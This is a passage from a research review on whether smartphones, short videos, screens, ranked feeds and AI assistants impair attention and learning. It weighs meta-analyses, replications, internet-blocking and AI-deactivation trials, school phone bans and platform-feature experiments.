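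These experiments only partly support the design argument. Benton's headline refers to push notifications, but Stothart and colleagues sent calls and texts, which would interrupt someone just as much on a phone from 2003. Still, a company that sends twenty alerts a day to bring users back is choosing to interrupt them twenty times.

### A silent phone on the desk

A stronger claim is that a phone impairs thinking even when it is silent and nobody touches it. In *Brain Drain*, Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017) proposed that resisting the urge to attend to a phone takes mental effort, which leaves less for other work. In two experiments, people took tests with their phones on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. The tests included operation span, which measures working memory by having people remember a series of items while they do sums, and Raven's matrices, which requires them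 to find the missing piece of a pattern. People with their phones on the desk did worse on both.

The participants did not do worse on the test of sustained attention. Ward and colleagues had predicted this, because they thought people could stay on task but would have less mental capacity available for it. Even before anyone tried to repeat the study, its findings did not show that phones ruin concentration, and newspaper readers who took it as proof of that were mistaken.

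Several attempts to replicate the "brain drain" effect failed. *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect* used the same tasks and phone locations as the original study's second experiment and found no difference between locations. Pileggi, Manara and colleagues write in *Smartphone and Cognitive Processes* that most replications have found no effect.

Three meta-analyses have since pooled the experiments, with somewhat different results. Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, combined 22 studies similar to Ward's and found a small overall effect (g = −0.14). It was larger for memory (−0.23) and not significant for attention (−0.07). Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, analysed each ability separately and found a significant effect only for working memory (d = −0.20). Hartanto, Lua and colleagues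 (2024), in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, pooled a wider range of outcomes from 33 studies and found almost no effect (d = −0.02). They also found no difference between types of task.

Parry's estimate implies that the average person with a phone on the desk scores lower on working memory than about 58% of people without one. Ward told Scientific American that Parry's results supported the original idea that phones interfere with working memory more than with sustained attention. Parry said the effect was smaller than earlier research had found.

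The failed replications are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the studies are far too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups. Most experiments on phone presence have had 20 to 50 people in total. Parry estimated that their average chance of detecting an effect of the size he found, known as statistical power, was between 5% and 20%. At 20%, four out of five studies would miss a real effect, and the few that detected it would overestimate its size.

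Schools have cited this research when banning phones, so classroom experiments are especially useful. *Does the mere presence of smartphones impact cognition in the high school classroom?* (le Roux, Parry and Feldman, 2025) reports two from South Africa. In a boys' school, 195 pupils had 20 minutes to solve 20 Raven's problems, with their silenced phones either face down on the desk or in a bag beside it. Those with phones on the desk averaged 12.95 correct answers and the others 12.38, the opposite of what brain drain predicts. After adjustment for grade and school marks, the difference could easily have been chance. In a girls' school, 115 pupils took the same test, and 25 of them handed their phones to the teacher in sealed envelopes. Those 25 did slightly better than the rest, but the difference was not consistent across analyses.

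The boys' experiment mainly tested whether seeing the phone matters, because a phone in a bag beside the desk is still close by. Le Roux and colleagues describe an earlier study by McKay in which some of 85 high-school students left their phones in another room. Those students did better on a reasoning task than students whose phones were in bags next to them, but the phone's location made no difference to performance on reading or a simple search task.

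Hartanto and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to think isolating people from their phones would make them more productive. The experiments don't support a conclusion that broad, because participants had silenced phones, a set task and a researcher or teacher in the room, so they had little chance to pick the phone up. When the history student puts her phone in a drawer, the main benefit may be that she doesn't start watching videos, and none of these experiments measured that.

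### Do heavy multitaskers lose focus?

In 2009, Eyal Ophir, Clifford Nass and Anthony Wagner published the study that did most to spread the idea of lasting damage. They used a questionnaire to estimate how much of people's media time was spent using two or more media at once, such as texting while watching television. They then compared heavy multitaskers, who scored at least one standard deviation above the average, with light multitaskers, who scored at least one below. The heavy multitaskers were worse at ignoring irrelevant items, made more errors as a memory task got harder, and were slower to switch between tasks. The average effect size was large (d = 0.95).

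Ophir and colleagues tested people in a laboratory but did not assign anyone to multitask, so the results, like those of a survey, may reflect distractible people being more inclined to multitask. The groups were also small, with 15 to 22 people in each.

Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017), in *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, repeated the study twice, with 23 students in Indonesia and 30 in the Netherlands. They used the original computer programs and tested the seven main findings each time, for a total of 14 tests. If the effects had been as large as Ophir and colleagues reported, about 11 of the 14 tests should have succeeded, but only five did. Nearly all the differences ran in the original direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same few people took all the tests. A group that happened to contain several distractible people would do worse on most of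 them.

They then pooled 39 results from their own and earlier studies. Heavy multitaskers were more distractible in 25 of these and less distractible in 11, and the average difference was d = 0.17. Even that may be too high. Chance should make some small studies overestimate an effect and others underestimate it. Here, many small studies reported large effects and few reported effects near or below zero, which suggests that researchers or journals had left disappointing results unpublished. One correction for this reduced the average to 0.07 and another to almost zero. Statisticians disagree about how well such corrections work, but the estimate depends too heavily on them to be reliable.

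The questionnaire may also hide a real effect. It measures the share of media time that people spend multitasking, so someone who texts through one hour of television a day can get the same score as someone who does so for sixteen hours. If years of multitasking did weaken attention, the total hours should matter more than the share.

Later work has not revived the original claim. Parry and le Roux (2021), in *“Cognitive control in media multitaskers” ten years on*, combined 118 results and again found a small association, whose size depended on which abilities researchers tested and how they measured them. Abrahamse, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *Media-multitasking and attentional control*, note that some studies have found heavy multitaskers to be worse at task switching, some have found no difference, and some have found them to be better. Heavy multitaskers might be better because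 they get a lot of practice at switching.

### Short videos between tasks

Experiments can assign people to watch short videos, which makes causes easier to identify. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) studied prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as buying milk on the way home. They had 60 people hold an intention in mind during a task and interrupted them with a break, in which they used TikTok, Twitter or YouTube, or did nothing. Only those who used TikTok became significantly worse at remembering what they had meant to do.

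Twitter also had an endless feed, ranked by its owner to keep people reading. If the contrast with TikTok is real, it suggests that the harm comes from short video and rapid changes of subject rather than from engagement optimisation in general. But each of the four conditions had only about 15 people. With groups that small, an effect would have to be about one standard deviation to have a good chance of reaching significance, so the experiment could have missed moderate harm from Twitter and YouTube.

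*Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) extends the result to the intention to stop watching. On this view, the history student might decide to watch for five minutes and then forget her decision, much as she might forget the milk. This is a plausible explanation for some of her twenty minutes. It differs from the impulsiveness in Kleinberg and colleagues' model because a reminder would fix it. But Chiossi and colleagues did not test it. They interrupted a task and then returned people to it, whereas the student would have to remember her plan while the videos were still playing.

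*The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* reports two newer experiments, only one of which found the effect. In the first, people who had watched short videos remembered their intentions less accurately than a control group. In the second, participants had only a single cue to watch for, and the groups did not differ significantly. The proposed explanation is "attention residue", meaning that part of the mind is still on the last video, leaving less attention for a demanding task. This would explain both results, but so would a single-cue task that was too easy to reveal a difference.

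*Swiping Disrupts Switching* describes an experiment that was more careful about what people watched. The researchers asked 65 students at Peking University to open TikTok and collected the fifth to tenth videos it recommended to each. They removed advertisements, politics and anything explicit or frightening, which left 120 clips averaging 25 seconds. One group swiped through these on a phone at their own pace, while another watched a 30-minute nature documentary on the same phone. Both groups then took a task-switching test in which a cue announced the next task. The group that had watched the clips made less use of the cue to prepare.

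Both groups watched video on a phone, so screens in general can't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't establish which part of the short-video app was responsible. The clips were faster and more emotional than the documentary, they kept changing subject, and people had to swipe. The feed didn't adapt to each participant, since everyone in the group drew on the same 120 clips. Researchers could isolate the effect of swiping by showing the same clips to two groups and letting them play automatically for one. They could isolate the effect of changing subjects by cutting the documentary into 25-second pieces and shuffling them.

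*Losing Track of Time on TikTok?* (Jiang, Yan and Yang, 2025) tested the popular claim that short videos make people lose track of time. In the experiment, 56 students watched short videos and read articles for equal periods, either about five minutes or about sixteen, and then estimated how long each had lasted. Session length affected their estimates, but whether they watched or read had no significant effect. People may still spend much longer on videos than on articles at home, where nobody ends the session. If so, it is probably because they keep watching, not because they misjudge how much time has passed.

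All of this research is new, and the samples are about as small as those in the early work on phone presence and multitasking, where the first estimates turned out to be too large. Across the experiments, people do worse on some tasks just after a session of short videos, but the results so far differ on which tasks, and few of the findings have been independently replicated.

### Reading on paper and on screens

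If screens themselves impair reading, people should read worse on a screen with no feed, links or notifications than on paper. Researchers have tested this many times.

*Don't throw away your printed books* (Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) pooled 54 studies from 2000 to 2017 with 171,055 participants, about 97% of whom came from four very large studies. It included only studies that used essentially the same text on paper and on screen, without hyperlinks or web navigation. Comprehension was 0.21 standard deviations better on paper, so about 58% of people reading on paper understood more than the average person reading on a screen. Leaving out the four large studies barely changed the result. The gap was the same whether researchers compared different groups of people or had the same people read both ways.

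Virginia Clinton's 2019 meta-analysis also found an advantage for reading on paper, and later research on handheld devices such as tablets still finds a slight one. These findings are much more consistent than those on phone presence or multitasking.

The gap depends on what people read and how. In Delgado and colleagues' analysis, it was 0.27 for informational texts and absent for stories, although only seven comparisons used stories alone. It was 0.26 when readers had a time limit and 0.09 when they set their own pace, though the smaller figure could be chance. The gap also looked smaller on handheld devices than on computers, and when readers didn't have to scroll, but neither difference was statistically significant. A gap of 0.17 remained when everyone answered the questions on paper, so the awkwardness of taking a test on a computer can't fully explain it.

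Paper helps most with texts like the history student's chapter, especially if she has to finish it before bed. Reading a novel on an e-reader is probably fine.

Delgado and colleagues point out that 0.21 is about two-thirds of what a primary-school child gains in reading comprehension in a year. This gives a sense of scale, but it could mislead readers into thinking that reading on a screen sets a child back eight months. The child understands that one text less well, and can make up the difference by reading the printed version. Most of the comparisons between screen and print also involved undergraduates.

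One explanation for the gap is that people misjudge how well they are reading. Delgado and colleagues describe an experiment by Ackerman and Lauterman in which students studied texts, predicted their scores and then took a test. Under time pressure, students who read on a computer were more overconfident and scored lower than those who read on paper. With unlimited time, the two groups did equally well. A reader who wrongly believes she has understood a page has no reason to read it again, and this mistake lowers her score more when time is limited.

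Scrolling may also make it harder to remember where something was on the page. But Sidi and colleagues found that screens hurt performance even on logic problems of about 77 words, which needed no scrolling. This happened when people were short of time or were told the problems were a preliminary exercise. Both conditions give people an excuse to try less hard, and people seem more likely to do so on a screen. When researchers had people write keywords summarizing the text, or told them the task was important, the screen disadvantage could disappear.

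People understand a plain page of text less well on a computer than on paper, even though the page has no advertiser, ranking system or autoplay. This counts against the claim that platform design explains everything. Postman and Carr would have predicted the gap, but Iacono would not. It supports Postman and Carr only modestly, because it is small, disappears for stories and can be overcome by telling readers to write down keywords. If the medium determined how people think, such a simple instruction shouldn't be enough.

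Defenders of the design argument could reply that people bring habits from social media even to a screen without distractions. According to the "shallowing hypothesis", years of quick rewards such as likes have taught people to skim anything on a screen. Delgado and colleagues found some support for this. The advantage of paper grew by about 0.01 a year, or 0.17 over the whole period, although screens became sharper and readers more used to them. A fixed property of screens can't easily explain a growing gap. But the year of publication is a crude measure of exposure to social media, since research methods and devices also changed. A direct test would compare the gap in heavy users of feeds with the gap in other people, or measure it before and after a long break from feeds.

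Even if the reply is correct, it describes a bad habit more than a lost ability. In the studies that tested the same people on screen and on paper, they read better as soon as they were given paper. If social media had destroyed their capacity for careful reading, they would have read badly in both formats, and comparing the two would not have revealed the loss.

The wider design of a text can also help people who read on screens. Le Roux and colleagues cite a review by Díaz and colleagues, which found that well-designed digital texts can lead to better comprehension than paper. Delgado and colleagues excluded features that exist only on screens, so their results apply to digital copies of printed pages. A digital history chapter with a question for the student every few paragraphs might lead to better comprehension than either a printed chapter or a digital copy of it.

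### From minutes to years

Abrahamse and colleagues report broad agreement that using media during another task immediately makes people worse at that task, but no robust answer to whether the harm lasts. The theory behind a lasting effect is that someone who gives in to every interruption gets less practice at resisting and gradually becomes worse at it. An experiment lasting one afternoon can't test this, because it measures only the immediate effects of interruption.

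A poor score just after watching videos could also reflect lower effort rather than lower ability. Abrahamse and colleagues point out that people do better on the Stroop test and on task switching when they expect a reward, so these tests partly measure how much effort someone chooses to make. Half an hour of entertaining clips might make the test seem unusually dull. As with PISA, rewarding a random half of the participants for correct answers would help to distinguish the two explanations.

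A single session also can't rule out lasting harm from short videos. Someone who has watched for an hour a day over three years has seen nearly 1,100 hours of them. Another half hour in a laboratory adds about 0.05% to that total, and the control group has usually watched just as much at home. If those years had already weakened everyone's attention, the experiment would find no difference between the groups. Changing daily life for longer creates a bigger contrast, as when Castelo and colleagues had people block mobile internet for two weeks.

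## Trials that take phones, platforms or AI away

### Two weeks without mobile internet

The trial by Castelo and colleagues included 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32. They agreed to install an app called Freedom, which blocked the internet on their phones over both Wi-Fi and mobile data, but they could still go online on a laptop or tablet. About half, chosen at random, started straight away. The others used their phones as usual for two weeks, then blocked the internet while the first group had it back. In this crossover design, the second group served as a control group while they waited.

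Participants took a five-minute online version of the city-and-mountain task at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. The attention scores below are d′, and the screen times come from screenshots that 158 people uploaded all three times.

| | Start | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily screen time, group that blocked first | 314 min | 161 min | 265 min |
| Daily screen time, group that blocked second | 336 min | 322 min | 190 min |
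| Attention score, group that blocked first | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Attention score, group that blocked second | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

Attention improved in each group during its two weeks without mobile internet. With the groups combined, the gain was 0.23 standard deviations. Castelo and colleagues calculated this by dividing the average gain by the standard deviation of individual changes. Dividing by the standard deviation of people's starting scores, roughly 0.7 points, gives nearly the same figure.

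The combined figure compares people with their earlier selves, so practice might explain the improvement. The first two weeks are a fairer test, because only one group was blocking the internet. That group gained 0.16 points while the waiting group lost 0.04, which makes practice an unlikely explanation. Even so, only 59% of the blocking group improved over those two weeks. In the waiting group 46% did, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

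### The comparison with ten years of ageing

An article from the McCombs School of Business, part of researcher Adrian Ward's university, publicised the result as equivalent to reversing ten years of age-related cognitive decline. The comparison comes from the paper, which based it on a 2015 study by Fortenbaugh and colleagues in which about 10,000 people of different ages took the same test.

The comparison with age-related decline is fair as a statement of size, but it sounds more impressive than it is because sustained attention declines slowly. A gain of 0.23 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 59th percentile. In Fortenbaugh's data, scores peaked in the early forties, so a typical participant in the phone trial, at 32, had no decline to reverse. Castelo and colleagues also describe the same gain as about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults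 with ADHD.

### Who complied and who dropped out

Only 266 of the 467 participants set up the block, and 119 kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days, the researchers' threshold for compliance. McCombs School of Business overstates this when it says that a quarter of participants went the full two weeks offline. All three surveys were completed by 313 people, and the attention results come from 244.

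Similar proportions of the two groups dropped out, so dropout probably didn't cause the difference between them. But people who stayed had better attention at the start (an average score of 2.79) than people who left after the first survey (2.53). The results may therefore not apply to people who find it hardest to concentrate, who are also the most likely to want help.

Castelo and colleagues call their main analysis intention-to-treat because it included people who had not complied. But it excluded people who had not finished the study. About 80% of the finishers had set up the block, compared with 57% of everyone who signed up. The main result therefore describes people willing to complete such a study. An analysis of all the available data gave consistent results.

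Compliance also made little difference. The gain was 0.26 standard deviations among the compliers and 0.23 among all finishers. Since compliers made up 38% of the finishers, the rest must have improved by roughly 0.21, even though some of them never switched the block on. Castelo and colleagues take this as a sign that people can benefit from just cutting down. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if part of the gain came from something other than the block, such as greater effort on the test.

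Participants had reasons to make that effort. They knew the study was about how phones affect well-being, 83% of them were keen to use their phones less, and after two weeks without mobile internet they may have wanted to see a result. Expectations seem to affect the questionnaire more than the test. The waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention after two weeks in which nothing about their phones had changed, but their test scores did not improve. This doesn't rule out extra effort after the block, because the waiting group had not yet given anything up. A better control group would do something else that they believed would help, such as a daily breathing exercise.

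### Whether the gain lasted

After the first group got mobile internet back, its average attention score fell from 2.91 to 2.85. The drop was not statistically significant, and the score was still 0.10 above its starting level, but a gain that small is hard to tell from chance in a group of 131 people. Castelo and colleagues report that well-being and mental health stayed significantly above their starting levels, but they don't say whether attention did. The group was also still using its phones for 49 minutes a day less than before the trial, so any remaining benefit might depend on people continuing to use their phones less.

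The improvement suggests that if phones had been weakening these people's attention, much of the harm could be undone within two weeks. The researchers tested people only at the end of the block, so we don't know how quickly they improved. If everyone had also been tested on the first day, an immediate improvement would have pointed to momentary distraction, and a gradual one to some slower recovery.

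Castelo and colleagues looked for explanations in how people spent their time. During the block, participants slept about 17 minutes longer a night and spent more time seeing friends, exercising and being outdoors. These changes accounted for much of the improvement in mood, but none explained the gain in attention. The researchers suggest that people may have practised concentrating on one thing, but the trial did not measure this.

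### What the block took away

If the history student had taken part and then concentrated better, her improvement would fit three explanations. Iacono could credit the loss of the feed. Someone who blames interruptions could credit the lack of WhatsApp messages from the student's mother, which would have distracted her even if nobody had designed the app to be compulsive. Someone who thinks screens are bad in themselves could credit the two and a half hours less she spent looking at one each day.

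The block mainly removed constant access to the internet by phone. Participants could still open TikTok or YouTube on a laptop, so much of the design meant to maximise engagement was still available to them. The trial is therefore good evidence about the effects of constant access but poor evidence about the effects of that design.

Ward told the McCombs School of Business that companies might respond to the findings by selling subscriptions, so that users don't face flashy ads meant to get clicks. This would change the business model, which is one thing people mean by "design". But participants lost access to subscription apps as well as free ones, so the trial didn't test whether paid apps are any better for attention.

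Castelo and colleagues want to see narrower blocks tested, and trials that remove a single feature are narrower still. They note that in an earlier experiment, giving up Facebook alone improved well-being only about a fifth as much as their own block did. They give no comparable figure for attention.

### Phone bans in classrooms

School bans take phones away for part of the day, usually from students who didn't ask for it, so studies of bans don't have to rely on volunteers who want to cut down. Studies that follow particular schools or classes are more informative than PISA's comparison between countries.

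Knowledge at Wharton's *Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades* describes the largest randomised trial, which involved nearly 17,000 students at ten higher education institutions in India. Alp Sungu and two colleagues randomly chose some cohorts to put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture. After a semester, grades in those cohorts were 0.07 standard deviations higher. An earlier version of their paper gave 0.086, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025).

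An effect of 0.07 standard deviations means that the average student without a phone does better than about 53% of students with one. Students who had been struggling gained about twice as much, while those in science and engineering gained little. Observers who visited unannounced saw fewer disruptions and less off-topic conversation. They also saw teachers using their own phones less, although the rule applied only to students. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better teaching rather than from students paying more attention.

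American researchers have had to work without random assignment. Florida banned phones in lessons statewide in 2023, which left no unaffected schools to compare. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, Figlio and Özek (2025) instead compared schools within one large district, where pupils had to keep their phones silenced and in their bags all day. They used location data to estimate how many phones were active in each school, and subtracted the activity on days when only staff came in. One group was the third of schools with the most student phone activity before the ban, and the other was the third with the least. If phones were lowering pupils' scores, scores should have risen more in the schools with the most activity.

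The ban raised test scores slightly in its second year. Schools with heavy phone use gained 0.6 percentile points relative to the others, and 1.1 on the spring tests, which count most. A gain of 1.1 points would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The true effect could be larger, because the ban also applied to the comparison schools. But unexcused absences also fell, which may account for nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools, since pupils who attend more lessons can learn more without concentrating better. In the first year, before any clear overall benefit appeared, the ban raised suspensions by about 12%.

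In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied a stricter method nationwide. Nearly 5,000 American schools now have students seal their phones on arrival in magnetically locked pouches from the company Yondr. The researchers compared changes in schools that adopted the pouches with changes in similar schools that did not. Teachers in the adopting schools reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons had fallen from 61% to 13%.

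Over three years, the average gain in test scores was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out a gain above about 0.008 standard deviations. High schools gained around 0.024, mostly in mathematics, while middle schools lost about half that amount. Pupils did not report paying more attention in class either. These reports were the study's closest measure of attention, but they are among its less reliable results because the schools with data on it already had somewhat different trends before the pouches were introduced.

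### The November 2026 results

A third large American study came out in November 2026, and journalists described its findings very differently. Prothero (2026), in *Students Made More Math, Reading Progress After Their Schools Banned Phones*, reported that achievement grew faster in schools that banned phones for the whole school day. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, wrote that the study, like the two before it, had found remarkably little benefit. ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026) called the benefit "modest".

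These descriptions are compatible. Political Wire's *School Phone Bans Are Gradually Improving Test Scores* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that maths and reading scores in schools with strict bans improved as if pupils had an extra week or two of school a year. An American school year has about 36 weeks, so this is an extra 3% to 6%, or 0.6 to 1.1 points at PISA's average rate of 20 points a year. If pupils gained that much again in each of six years of secondary school, the total would be about 3 to 7 points. That would be well worth the cost of a phone pouch, but it would reverse only a small part of the 28-point fall in reading. The tests differ, so this is only a rough estimate.

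### Why the school results differ

Bans vary in how much they change phone use, partly because the word "ban" covers both locked pouches and rules that pupils ignore. In *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use*, Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025) compared 20 English secondary schools that prohibited recreational phone use with 10 that permitted it. Sixteen of the 20 schools with bans only required pupils to keep their phones switched off in their bags. Among the 1,227 pupils studied, those at the stricter schools did no better or worse in English, mathematics or classroom behaviour.

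That comparison is too imprecise to show that bans don't work, though it is often cited as evidence that they don't. The main outcome was mental well-being, and the researchers measured attainment by asking teachers whether each pupil was below target. For mathematics, the results are consistent with a ban that halves the odds of being below target and with one that doubles them. The findings on phone use are more informative. Pupils in the stricter schools spent 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours, but their total weekday use was not detectably different. They may have made up the time at home.

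*The Consequences of Cellphone Restrictions in Classrooms* (Shi and Villarroel, 2026) studied restrictions in Chile that reduced phone use only modestly. According to Allcott and colleagues' summary, it found no measurable improvement in test scores. Weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because the pouches reduced phone use a great deal and average scores still hardly changed.

What students do instead probably matters as much. Allcott and colleagues suggest that pupils without phones may talk to their neighbours or watch videos on school laptops. A college student in a lecture may have fewer alternatives to listening. A ban also rules out lessons that make good use of phones. LSE's *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* (2025) reports research in which older teenagers learned more when teachers built phones into their lessons.

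The studies also measure different things. Course grades reflect what a lecturer taught that semester, so a few months of better listening can raise them. Standardised tests of reading and mathematics draw on years of learning, so one year of slightly better lessons will barely raise scores. High-school pupils used their phones more than middle-school pupils did, which may be why only the high schools gained from pouches. Schools that are still confiscating phones in the first year of a ban may see its drawbacks before its benefits.

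Older studies from other countries are just as mixed. Allcott and colleagues list gains in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, better grades for girls in Norway, and no academic effect in Sweden.

These results provide little evidence about lasting attention and none about the effects of phones at home. Pupils get their phones back at the end of the day, so if an evening of short videos weakens their concentration the next morning, a school ban does not prevent that. The small gains suggest only that phones in class do little measurable harm to the average pupil's learning, or that pupils find other distractions.

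### Removing or adding a whole platform

A ban on social media accounts is closer to a test of the design argument, because it leaves the rest of the phone working. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. It is too early to know whether this has affected attention or learning, because the age limit has been in force for less than a year and Australian pupils sat the PISA 2025 tests before it began.

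The limit's effect will be hard to measure even with more time, because it began everywhere at once. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over, but the law could change the older group's habits too, since a 16-year-old may find little on Instagram if her friends are still 15. Some younger children will also keep their accounts by lying about their age, so the comparison would understate the effect of a properly enforced limit.

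The Australian rules could be especially useful because children can still watch some videos, on YouTube for example, without logging in. They lose their subscriptions and the feed based on their account history, but keep the screen and the videos. If those who switched to watching this way concentrated better, personalised recommendations would be a more plausible cause than they are when concentration improves after a block on all mobile internet.

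Facebook reached American colleges one after another from 2004, creating a natural experiment in adding a platform rather than removing one. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students before and after it arrived. Allcott and colleagues report that the study found worse mental health and academic performance after the arrival. Most of those colleges had Facebook before it introduced its News Feed in September 2006, so these students had profiles, photographs and messages but no endless ranked feed. If the effect is real, a social network can harm students' work without the features that critics now blame most, perhaps just by leading students to compare themselves with others.

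### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. About half, chosen at random, had to give them up for fourteen days and the rest for one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

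Of the 306 people assigned to two weeks without AI, 214 (70%) finished the trial and complied fully, compared with about 25% in the phone trial. Giving up AI may have been easier than giving up mobile internet, or people may have persisted because they received an $80 bonus only if they complied, whereas Castelo and colleagues paid everyone regardless.

The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would feel they had made some sacrifice, which should make their expectations more similar. The one-day break was also meant to keep dropout even, but 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. The adjustment works only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics and answers, those who left were similar to those who stayed.

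Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and the difference in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks. Working hours did not differ measurably between the groups. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. General well-being and mood did not change significantly.

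About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, rather than for company. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the two-week group mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversation. A history student who lost her chatbot might phone a classmate about a chapter, and they would probably talk about other things as well.

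The benefit was unrelated to how much time people said they spent with AI each day, but it was larger for those who had held an account longer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that harm grows with engagement, and fits better with displacement, in which people gradually turn to the tool instead of asking someone else. However, people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

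Zhao and colleagues asked people how long they worked and on what, but did not examine the quality of the work or test attention, memory, learning or reasoning. Their closest measure to a cognitive outcome was a questionnaire on psychological needs, in which the two-week group reported feeling 0.18 standard deviations more competent at the follow-up. This does not show that their abilities improved, and they may have felt more competent because they were proud of having managed without a tool for two weeks.

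Adding a short piece of unaided writing at the beginning and end would have been easy, but a result of no change would be hard to interpret. An office worker whose writing had grown rusty might recover quickly, while a student who had never learned to summarise a chapter would improve only as much as anyone can in two weeks. A trial testing the effects of lost practice would have to last at least a school term.

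### School bans on AI

School districts may unintentionally provide that longer trial. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Researchers could study both as they have phone bans, by comparing changes in test scores with those in similar districts. They could also use Figlio and Özek's method, comparing Los Angeles schools where pupils used chatbots heavily before the moratorium with schools where few did. School network records of visits to chatbot sites could replace location data.

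State tests would be a good outcome measure for such a trial, because pupils take them without a chatbot. Homework is the main obstacle. A locked pouch keeps a phone out of a lesson, but a school can do little to stop pupils using chatbots at home, as the history student did. If scores didn't change, pupils might just have kept using chatbots. Teachers may also respond to a ban by moving essays into class time. Scores could then rise because pupils were writing more under supervision, which a district could arrange without a ban.

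## Trials that change one feature of a platform

Trials that change a single feature test the design argument more directly than internet blocks and phone bans do. Researchers have run a number of these trials, but most measured how much people used a product or what they thought about politics, and very few measured attention.

### Autoplay on Netflix

Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested autoplay with 76 American Netflix users in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). Some turned autoplay off, while a control group left it on. The researchers then compared everyone's viewing records with those from the previous six months. Without autoplay, people watched 21 fewer minutes a day on average, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter.

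The pauses themselves account for very little of this reduction. People without autoplay took about 24 seconds longer to start the next episode, which adds up to less than two minutes over an evening of five episodes. The rest came from people stopping sooner. This fits the two-selves model, in which a brief pause gives the reflective self a chance to end the session. The time between sessions did not change, so people did not make up for a short session by coming back earlier.

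Some participants may have wanted the extra viewing. The University of Chicago reports that about half of all participants would turn autoplay back on, including one who liked not having to get out of bed.

An estimate from 76 people is also rough, and Netflix viewing records don't show what people did with the time they saved. Someone who stopped watching at ten o'clock may have gone to sleep or opened TikTok, and her concentration the next day could depend on which she did.

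Netflix has also tested a change to its recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that better recommendations raised viewing by 0.37%, or about 13 seconds per hour. The trial compared a good system with a slightly better one, so the result doesn't mean that recommendations matter less than autoplay. The paper cites an estimate that returning to the main algorithm of ten years ago would cut the number of days on which people watch anything by 4%. The trial does show that a company can detect an effect this small by experimenting on its own customers.

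### Ranked and chronological feeds

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of feed ranking that the researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. For three months, some consenting users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranked feeds. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. Those with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram.

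The chronological feeds also contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. If users' concentration had improved, the researchers could not have told whether the new ranking or the different content was responsible.

Guess and colleagues measured political knowledge, which is closer to learning than anything in the Netflix trials, and found no significant change. They did not test concentration, and a test of political facts can't detect whether someone has become better at following a long argument. Still, people showed no sign of having learned more about politics once they had a less compelling feed.

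In Twitter's internal A/B tests, people likewise spent longer on a ranked feed than on a chronological one. To test whether users preferred what the ranking chose, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the tweets that each participant would have seen in either feed and asked for the participant's opinion of them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The ranking amplified emotionally charged content and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

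This is good evidence that what people click on differs from what they say they want, which the design argument depends on. But Milli and colleagues also found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences could show people more content that reinforces what they already believe. A feed that people approve of may still be bad for them in other ways, and the researchers did not examine whether it would be better for their attention.

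A newer trial on X (formerly Twitter) suggests that turning an algorithm on may affect users differently from turning it off. Researchers assigned nearly 5,000 users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on moved people's political views to the right, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. One of the researchers, Philine Widmer, told PsyPost (2026) that turning the algorithm off in the Meta study had not measurably affected political attitudes. Her team suspected that a person's first exposure to an algorithm permanently changes their behaviour. For example, people may keep following accounts the algorithm showed them.

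Trials of attention could have the same problem. Suppose that years ago, ranked feeds got people into the habit of checking their phones whenever they were bored. Giving them a chronological feed for a few weeks might not undo the habit, and researchers would wrongly conclude that ranking had never affected it.

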